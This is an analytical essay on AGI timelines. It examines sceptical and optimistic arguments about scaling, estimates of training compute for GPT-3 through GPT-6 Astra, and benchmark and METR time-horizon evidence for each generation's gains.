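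More thinking has a different drawback, because the developer or the customer pays for it with every question. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, once gave this as a reason to expect a slowdown. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, he attributed more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to extra thinking time, a gain that developers couldn't easily repeat. He partly withdrew the point in July 2026, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had found that the models were thinking for longer largely because people were giving them bigger jobs. On METR's tasks, the cost of a success had stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge. That is one analysis of one set of mostly programming tasks, but it is direct evidence against the idea that longer thinking was about to make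 the models too expensive to compete with human workers.

Ord himself gives the best reply to the whole argument. A very inefficient method can still reach its goal if the goal is valuable enough and there is enough money to spend on it. Early believers in scaling saw that a company could afford thousands of times more compute than anyone had used, and that a machine able to do half of all human work would repay the expense. A small fall in error can also make a model much more useful, as with the job of 1,000 steps.

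OpenAI has since made the stronger claim that more compute brings proportionally more revenue, and published graphs showing that both had roughly tripled each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord replies that the causation more likely runs the other way, with revenue determining how much compute OpenAI can afford. He doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue. This doubt seems justified, since sales also depend on competitors, prices and how many people have yet to try the product.

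In the same thread, Ord says he is neutral on whether the scaling laws will continue to hold, and accepts that a new way of using compute may take over whenever an old one runs out. He forecasts that scaling's contribution to AI progress will fall by about half, with only a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027 on. A large improvement in September 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, therefore does not refute his forecast.

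His view had barely moved by July 2026, when he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). By this he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of science, which is a higher bar than AGI. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred, and he said he couldn't rule out nine months. He rightly treats the diminishing returns he describes as a reason to widen his forecast.

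### What people made of GPT-5

Many people first saw diminishing returns with GPT-5. Expectations were high after Altman's talk of a PhD-level expert, but Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, found the model slightly better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others. Within days, more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring back the older GPT-4o.

In *GPT-5* (2025), Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He wrote that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each struck people as a radical advance, but that GPT-5 was barely better than xAI's month-old Grok 4 and did worse than Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It also still lost track of the rules of chess. Bettors on the prediction site Polymarket lowered their odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August from 75% to 14% within an hour.

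In *GPT-5* (2025), a University of Edinburgh commentary, the AI researcher Michael Rovatsos identified the router as GPT-5's main technical novelty. OpenAI had announced no new algorithm or data for the deeper reasoning model, so he speculated that it might just make existing models work harder on a question. He thought OpenAI might in effect be admitting that language models couldn't get much better.

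The router is poor evidence that progress has slowed, because a company with hundreds of millions of users wants to save money on easy questions whether its best models are improving quickly or not at all. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with much less compute than another 70-fold increase would have required, so the launch couldn't show what such an increase would bring.

The rest of the evidence from that week has similar problems. The Polymarket bet was about which company would be ahead. When OpenAI's odds collapsed, bettors were moving their money to its competitors, which is not a sign that they thought the whole field had stalled. The petitioners preferred GPT-4o, but they may have preferred it for its manner rather than its ability. The comparison with Grok 4 covers one month of the industry's progress, whereas people remembered GPT-4 in comparison with a model almost three years older.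 Although GPT-5 seemed disappointing to the public, Wiblin describes it as "bang on the existing capabilities trend".

The view that GPT-5 marked the end of rapid progress turned out to be wrong within four months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. In December, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Tens of thousands of others had a similar experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which they could trust with whole projects.

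Marcus has changed his emphasis more than his conclusion. In December 2025, Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported that he still thought language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was more complimentary, but he didn't accept Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. He said the key unknown was how robust its ability to build symbolic models was, and he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world.

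*The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, November 2026) makes a largely financial case against generative AI. Training costs keep rising, competition keeps prices low, and the models may not improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. The last claim is a considerable retreat from August 2025, when Marcus said that the technology had hit a wall. The financial case also has less to do with AGI, because a technology can work even if its investors lose fortunes, as happened with Britain's railways in the 1840s. A financial collapse would matter here mainly by ending the growth in compute. A forecast that relies on that growth, like Aschenbrenner's, would then fail for a reason unrelated to what language models can learn.

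### Abilities that another GPT might not bring

Other sceptics think that larger GPT models would not lead to AGI even if compute were free, because the models learn in the wrong way. They expect scaling to improve existing skills without bringing the models any closer to certain missing abilities, usually continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release, and the human ability to generalize from a few examples.

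Someone who corrects a model's mistake on Monday has to correct it again on Tuesday, unless the software has saved a note. Models also learn less efficiently than people. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 needed about 150,000 times as many tokens. The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* points out that the usual argument that AGI is near depends on making up for this inefficiency with ever more data and compute, and the cost of scaling then becomes a problem.

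Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but won't be a language model. He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds them.

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry special weight because he was OpenAI's chief scientist and the scaling laws had convinced him. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was now returning to an age of research. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalize far worse than people. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Most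 people would expect a better career for a student who did nearly as well after only 100 hours. He guessed that a system that could learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, points out that a language model learns mostly by imitating text whose writers had already worked things out. Humanity as a whole had nobody to imitate, yet over thousands of years it invented language, farming and science. Byrnes doubts that a population of language models, sealed off with no human text about these things, would do the same. He expects that ability to come from a different kind of learning algorithm. Astra's contribution on gaps between primes shows that models can add to what they learned, though in a field where people can check each new step. A few theorems don't settle whether models could build up whole bodies of knowledge over a long time, which is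 what Byrnes doubts.

Marcus had been making a related point since 1998, when he showed that the neural networks of the time couldn't reliably extend a rule beyond the range of their training examples. He thought a 2025 study from Arizona State University had proved the same of the newest models. In that study, step-by-step reasoning broke down on problems unlike those in the training data. But the researchers mainly tested small transformers they had trained from scratch on artificial tasks, so the study shows that this kind of network can fail in this way, but not how often GPT-5 does.

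Many researchers share this scepticism. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, 76% of the 475 respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, where few people train models of GPT's size, and the people who chose to respond may not be typical of the field. The question's wording is a bigger problem, because the meaning of "current AI approaches" changes over time. Reinforcement learning on gradeable tasks was hardly one of them when OpenAI released GPT-4, but most people would include it now. A respondent could also think that scaling alone will fail and still expect AGI within ten years, because researchers will find whatever else it needs.

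Scott Alexander defends that combination of views in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a discovery as big as the transformer. He then estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for the next advance of that size is nine years. If AGI needs something as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years.

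Alexander then gives the dates by which there is a 25% chance of such an advance, which are much closer. The reasoning is that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one discovery and the next. There is a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter, and in that case the time left is at most a third of the time already gone. A third of nine years is three, and a third of sixteen is a little over five. In general, if a years have passed since the last discovery, the chance that the next comes within t years is:

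P = t ÷ (t + a)

Someone who believes that AGI needs a new method should still see about a one in four chance of finding it within three to five years. Alexander adds that, if anything, the wait should be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems are beginning to help them. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, but today's companies already have the data centers to give a promising new method enormous compute immediately.

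The formula also gives a 25% chance that a transformer-sized discovery takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that one on the scale of deep learning takes more than 48. It uses no information about the problem, so it would give the same answer for any field whose last great discovery was nine years ago. And the next big discovery might not be the one that AGI needs, or AGI might need two. Still, Alexander only has to show that needing a new method doesn't mean AGI is a long way off. The arithmetic is good enough for that, and Sutskever's own range starts at five years.

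But accepting this reply means giving up part of the claim about GPT, even if it supports an early date for AGI. If a new learning method arrives in 2030 and leads to AGI, the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 will not have measured how close AGI was. The series would have contributed indirectly, by attracting the money, chips and researchers that made the discovery more likely. Alexander's second argument keeps more of the link between GPT's progress and AGI. He thinks new methods have mostly let scaling continue after an old method stopped converting compute into results, and that extrapolating the trend therefore works even if language models fail at some point. Ord allows for the same pattern, which he compares to Moore's law, but warns that nobody can guarantee that the next method will arrive in time.

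A more direct reply is that lists of missing abilities have been a poor guide to what models can't do. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 people in the industry were saying that AI agents couldn't do significant jobs until they gained continual learning or some other major improvement. Two months later the agents were doing significant programming projects, and as far as he could tell nobody had made progress on any of the supposed obstacles. Instead, more data, compute and reinforcement learning had made errors rarer. He still counts weak generalization and a lack of original insight among the reasons AGI could be far away.

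In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel drew the opposite lesson from a similar surprise. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Developers had overcome each obstacle he once thought decisive, including general understanding and reasoning, yet people still did most of that work. He concluded that he had underestimated how much a job involves. Both men have a point, since the sceptics underestimated the next model in their lists, and nearly everyone has expected the next model to make more possible than it did.

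### Patel's dilemma

Patel's own argument starts from how AI companies spend their money. They buy RL environments from a supply chain of firms, and each environment trains a model in a skill such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the rise in benchmark scores to the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts for questions and worked answers on exactly those skills.

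People don't need this advance training. A new employee who has never seen the company's accounting software learns it on the job. Patel says that if the models will soon learn on the job too, the advance training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. Since the companies keep buying training environments, he infers that they expect the models to remain poor at generalizing and at learning from experience.

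Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks this answer overlooks why she is valuable, which is that she can learn her own laboratory's way of preparing slides, and a different small task the next week, without anyone building a training program for each one. He sees the same gap in robotics. With a little practice, a person can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the hardware is adequate, but the robots cannot learn as quickly as their operators.

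One answer is that training a model in advance makes sense even if it could learn on the job, because a developer only has to do it once. Accountants each learn Excel separately, but every copy of a model has the skill as soon as one does. If an environment for a common program costs $1 million to build and the skill is useful in ten million people's work, the cost is ten cents per person. If the same $1 million went into teaching a model how one laboratory prepares its slides, for five biologists, the cost would be $200,000 per person. Patel accepts this answer for browsers and other common tools but rejects it for the local knowledge that people rely on most working days. These figures support his view, unless building an environment becomes thousands of times cheaper.

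Patel doesn't discuss a weakness in the first half of the dilemma, which is that "soon" could mean months or years. Say a set of financial environments costs $10 million and brings in an extra $2 million a month. It pays for itself in five months, so a company should buy it even if it is sure that models will learn like people in two years. A company that is unsure has still more reason to buy. The spending therefore shows that AI companies don't expect human-like learning within months, but it reveals very little about whether they expect it within five years, the period most people arguing about AGI have in mind.

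It also matters whether training on one set of skills improves others. If training on tasks that can be graded makes a model better at tasks that can't, developers can cover far more work than they have training environments for, and Patel is wrong that models will need endless separate training for each skill. Wiblin lists this among the biggest unknowns in forecasting AGI and says the companies have published almost nothing about it.

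Patel also argues from revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would gladly pay trillions for models that could replace them. In December 2025 he put AI developers' revenue four orders of magnitude below that. He disagrees with people who blame the gap on how slowly businesses adopt any new technology, and quotes Byrnes on skilled immigrants, who fit into an economy almost at once. An AGI should fit in even faster, since it could read all of a company's files in minutes.

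This is good evidence that the models of 2025 were not AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it. It is weaker evidence about timing, because revenue can rise quickly. By July 2026, Wiblin put the industry's revenue at more than $50 billion a year, about 1/600 of an assumed $30 trillion in wages.

The most serious challenge to the dilemma is that the trained skills might include AI research. A company could build environments for programming and running experiments, train a model in them, and have many copies of it look for the missing learning method. Both halves of the dilemma would then be true, but AGI could still be close. Patel compared this plan to the joke about the shop that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century.

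But an inventor doesn't need the invention's abilities. People who couldn't fly designed aircraft, and mediocre chess players wrote programs that beat the world champion. Research on learning methods also suits the models in one respect, because a researcher can test a proposed method by training a small network. The harder problem is that human researchers also learn on the job, spending months finding out which ideas fail and why. A model that can't retain such lessons has to rely on written notes.

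Patel also argued that a company that expected to automate research would have no need to teach its models PowerPoint. He underrates the need for money, since customers who want slides and spreadsheets help pay for the chips used for research. Wiblin points out that programming, the skill AI companies have worked on hardest, both sells well and helps with their own research, so their choice of what to train is consistent with wanting either revenue or automated research. In December 2025 Patel expected AGI in the next decade or two, and human-level continual learning perhaps 5 to 10 years after the first partial versions. He moved these forecasts much closer in November 2026.

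## How training compute changed from one generation to the next

Aschenbrenner and Ord disagree about what another generation's worth of training compute would achieve, but both measure compute in steps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-number version until GPT-5. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. Since then, a model's name has not reliably indicated how much compute was used to train it.

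### The size of each run

OpenAI published enough information to calculate training compute only for GPT-3, which used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. For the later models, outsiders estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. The estimates here assume a share of 30% to 40%, which is typical of large runs because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

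*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at 30 to 40% of their peak speed of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run used between 1.8 and 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 of the newer H100 chips, which are about three times as fast as A100s. The chip count is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. These figures give a total of 0.9 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle value of about 2.3 × 10²⁶. The ends of that range combine all the low guesses or all the high ones, so the true figure is more likely to be near the middle. At Epoch AI's prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, the middle estimate of the cost is about $390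 million.

GPT-5's training compute is harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks it was less than GPT-4.5's but is much less sure of the exact amount. It adds that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-5 was typical, it used perhaps 2 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* supports this range, since its headline implies that OpenAI built GPT-5 at least partly on earlier pretraining. OpenAI may have built it on GPT-4o, for which Epoch AI estimates 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

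OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, as Fried reports. 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, published by the Chinese business news service Yicai, adds that OpenAI's Aidan Clark said the company used these chips for pretraining. Nvidia's Jensen Huang identified them as Grace Blackwell chips in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The magazine's text mistakenly describes them as 100,000 server racks, which would hold about seven million GPUs at 72 per rack, more than OpenAI has.

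The length of Astra's training run is missing, and Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Each Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them would deliver between 0.6 × 10²⁷ and 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP if Astra's run took as long as GPT-4.5's. This estimate is rough because "more than 100,000" chips could mean 130,000, and lower-precision arithmetic would let the same chips do more operations.

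| Model | Where the figure comes from | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the previous whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Size and data published by OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ | |
| GPT-4 | Leaked hardware figures | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10²⁵ | About 70 times (60 to 90) |
| GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's hardware estimates | 0.9 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ | About 10 times (3 to 30) |
| GPT-5 | Inference from similar models | Perhaps 2 to 7 × 10²⁵ | About 1 to 3 times |
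| GPT-6 Astra | Number of chips stated by OpenAI, length of run assumed | 0.6 to 1.4 × 10²⁷ | About 25 times (8 to 70) |

GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's training compute. The traditional step between whole-numbered models is a hundredfold increase, or two tenfold increases, so the half number fits. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably also an attempt at GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023. If so, OpenAI found the model less impressive than it had hoped and saved the name GPT-5 for a better one. Comparing only the whole-numbered models would then make OpenAI's research look more regular than it was, because the comparison would leave out a disappointing candidate.

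### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less

Epoch AI's explanation is that money spent on post-training had come to improve models much more than the same money spent on pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they learned to use far more reinforcement learning effectively, which gave them reasoning models. Tripling post-training compute now improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute did. For a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining compute would cost an extra $400 million, while tripling post-training compute would cost an extra $4 million.

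Epoch AI estimates that the new methods also let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without making the model worse. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training, so the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million. The real amounts were larger, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4. The tenfold estimate is uncertain because it is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

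Post-training costs $2 million in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from using the money better. OpenAI could switch to the new methods only once, though it could keep using them on every larger model afterwards.

The saving explains how OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with less training compute. But OpenAI could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5, which would presumably have produced a better model than either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Each attempt at a reinforcement learning task takes longer and costs more with a larger model. Developers also have to collect enough good tasks and run experiments to find settings that work. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers were waiting for GPT-5.

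A full hundredfold step would also have required too many chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5's pretraining would have used around 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had kept to the pattern. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000. The company would have had to use around half of its chips for three months, even though it also needed them to answer users' questions and run experiments. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible".

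OpenAI's total computing capacity still grew quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts it at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity roughly tripled each year while the final training run shrank, so the smaller run was partly a choice about how to use the chips. A forecaster who looked only at GPT-5's training compute would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back.

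You believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded this as a disaster. The result shows that ten times the pretraining was a bad way to improve coding in early 2025. A sceptic about scaling would have predicted this and can read it as a failure of pretraining. But the scaling laws don't predict coding ability, so the result doesn't show that the pretraining achieved less than they predict. GPT-4.5 also had no reasoning stage, and coding is one of the skills that improve most with reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers.

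Epoch AI's account infers OpenAI's reasons from outside the company, which is a weakness too. Transformer's article adds little independent support because it relies heavily on Epoch AI. However, Epoch AI's account led to a prediction that Astra has since tested.

### How long post-training could stand in for pretraining

Post-training was a bargain because it was such a small part of the bill. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. Here is what would happen to its illustrative $22 million model at that rate, with pretraining held constant:

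| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | |
| After 4 months | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | 1.8 times |
| After 8 months | $20 million | $200 million | $220 million | 5.5 times |
| After 12 months | $20 million | $2 billion | $2.02 billion | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute less than doubles total training compute. The third multiplies the total by more than nine, and from then on post-training compute can grow only about as fast as the total. Grok 4 had already reached the table's second row by July 2025, if xAI's chart was accurate.

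Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't keep scaling reinforcement learning at the same rate for more than one or two years. In September, Epoch AI estimated that this rate could last not much more than a year.

As post-training grows, the original argument begins to favor pretraining. At the eight-month point in the table, tripling post-training would cost an extra $400 million, while tripling pretraining would cost only $40 million. If both still improve the model by similar amounts, pretraining is the better value. A developer should therefore return to larger pretraining runs once post-training has caught up, even if nothing has gone wrong with reinforcement learning. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected much the same, writing that pretraining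 wasn't dead but on hold until reasoning reached the same slow, steady returns.

### How the forecast for GPT-6 turned out

On this reasoning, Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, though it thought a shortage of good text or RL environments might prove the forecast wrong. OpenAI began moving back to pretraining with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* reports that the company trained that model on Blackwell systems in Abilene, Texas. Astra followed less than five months later.

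The forecast was right if OpenAI's "largest-ever" refers to compute. It could refer only to the number of chips, but the hardware makes this unlikely. Suppose GPT-4.5 used 100,000 H100s, the top of Epoch AI's range, for 165 days. Astra's chips are about two and a half times as fast, so the same number of them, running at the same efficiency, would have overtaken GPT-4.5 after 66 days. Using the middle estimates, Astra's run was about four times as large as GPT-4.5's.

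Astra's training run was probably the largest that anyone had publicly acknowledged, or close to it. The previous largest on Epoch AI's list was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Josh You had expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Astra may have reached that level a few months earlier than he expected, but this is uncertain because 10²⁷ falls in the middle of its estimated range.

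Astra's training run was still far smaller than the name GPT-6 would once have implied. If each generation used 100 times as much compute as the last, GPT-6 would use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Astra used about 40 times as much as GPT-4, with a range of roughly 20 to 80. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. OpenAI used four times as many chips for Astra as for GPT-4, and each was about eight times as fast, so a run of the same length would use about 32 times as much compute. In terms of compute, Astra is close to what people in 2023 expected GPT-5 to be.

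No company could have trained a GPT-6 of the traditional size, which would require ten thousand times as much compute as GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, training the GPT-6 would take almost four years. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money.

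### What still follows a trend

The compute behind OpenAI's largest models has grown more steadily than the names suggest. Aschenbrenner expected training compute to rise by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. Starting from GPT-4, this implies a factor of about 10 by the time of GPT-4.5, 16 by GPT-5 and 55 by Astra. The middle estimates of the actual increases are 10, between 1 and 3, and 40. GPT-4.5 and Astra are therefore close to his forecast, while GPT-5 is well below it. The ranges are wide enough that the close matches are partly luck, but the compute half of his forecast has been reasonably accurate so far, with a year to go.

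Growth has slowed. OpenAI's training compute rose by a factor of about 4.6 a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and by about 2.9 a year between GPT-4 and Astra. Epoch AI puts growth for the industry's largest language models at about 5 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over four years. Cheaper chips would shorten that time, as would devoting a larger share of OpenAI's chips to a single run or training for longer. There is little room left to train for longer, because training times have been growing about 1.4 times a year and Epoch AI expects them to reach the nine-month limit by around 2027.

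Anyone who forecasts by counting versions therefore has to specify how much compute separates them. If GPT-7 comes about thirteen months after GPT-6, as GPT-6 did after GPT-5, and the compute used in OpenAI's largest runs keeps tripling each year, GPT-7 will have about three times Astra's compute. Someone who expects "one more generation" to bring the improvement that GPT-4 brought over GPT-3 is assuming about 70 times as much compute.

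GPT-7 could still be a large improvement. GPT-5 surpassed GPT-4.5 at coding and search with less compute, so a better method can replace a larger training run, and OpenAI may well find another. The forecast then depends on how often researchers find such methods, which the scaling laws don't predict. An extrapolation from GPT-3 and GPT-4 mainly shows the effect of using much more compute in roughly the same way. The step to GPT-5 didn't test that, and the step to Astra combined more compute with newer methods in proportions that OpenAI hasn't published.

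Training compute is becoming harder to define. Epoch AI asks whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training data for it. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on text written by GPT-4.5, GPT-5's total would then include GPT-4.5's and so exceed it, and the reversal between them would disappear. Astra's total is similarly hard to define because other models helped to supervise its training.

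The change of unit also weakens the sceptics' case. No GPT model has yet used 100 times GPT-4's compute, so nobody can say that a full step of the old size has failed, any more than Aschenbrenner's supporters can say that two have succeeded. OpenAI may soon be able to try one. According to PC Gamer, Huang says there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. If they are Blackwell chips and OpenAI uses all of them for a training run as long as GPT-4's, the run will use about 130 times GPT-4's compute.

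## How large each generation's gain in ability was

Measurements of what the models can do suggest that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 roughly as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, though they differ on which improvement was larger, and few of them include GPT-3. If ability simply followed training compute, GPT-5 would have been a much smaller improvement, because GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, while GPT-5 probably used at most a few times as much as GPT-4.

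### Why one benchmark can't cover every generation

Epoch AI measured how many percentage points GPT-4 gained over GPT-3, and GPT-5 over GPT-4, on different sets of tests. For GPT-4, it used tests that people in AI often cited at the time, especially ones GPT-3 had done badly on. For GPT-5, it used tests that people cited after GPT-4 came out. Both models made large gains.

Epoch AI needed two sets of tests because the first had become too easy for newer models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, a gain of 42.5 points. GPT-5 could have gained at most 13.6 points more. Before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Researchers call such tests saturated because the best models all score near the maximum, so the tests no longer distinguish between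 them.

The newer tests, by contrast, are too hard to measure GPT-3's ability well. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the PhD-level science test, published scores are about 36% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-5, a gain of 50 points. Guessing gives 25%, not far below GPT-4's score, so the test could hardly have distinguished GPT-3 from a much weaker model.

GPT-5's gain of 50 points on one test doesn't show that it improved more than GPT-4, which gained 42.5 points on a different test. Choosing tests that the earlier model did badly on also leaves room for a large gain. The comparison is better evidence that progress didn't stall, since if GPT-5 had barely improved, it would still have failed the hard tests. Epoch AI itself calls the method naive and the choice of tests subjective. It also lacked some scores for the original GPT-4 and used later versions instead, including one from April 2024,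 which probably makes GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was.

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gains. A five-point gain removes a tenth of a model's errors if the model starts at 50%, but half of them if it starts at 90%.

### Measuring tasks in human time

The evaluator METR tries to put all the models on one scale by asking how long a task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version:

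1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and software grades the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on short tasks toward zero on long ones, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

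The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's first estimate of h for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, also gives the length at which GPT-5 succeeds 80% of the time, 25 minutes. These two points imply that b is about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones.

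The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Even when a model's overall success rate is 50%, its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

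METR's human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### Was GPT-5 a smaller step than GPT-4?

METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so most of the models have two estimates. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

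| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8.9 seconds | Not measured again |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |

On the original tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second multiple is smaller, but OpenAI also took less time over it. To compare the pace, one can convert each multiple into doublings:

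days per doubling = days between releases ÷ log₂(multiple)

GPT-4 came out 1,020 days after GPT-3 and made a 36-fold gain, which is 5.2 doublings, or one every 197 days. GPT-5 followed 877 days later and made a 25-fold gain, which is 4.6 doublings, or one every 189 days. Progress on these tasks was therefore slightly faster in the second step, although GPT-5 used little or no more training compute than GPT-4.

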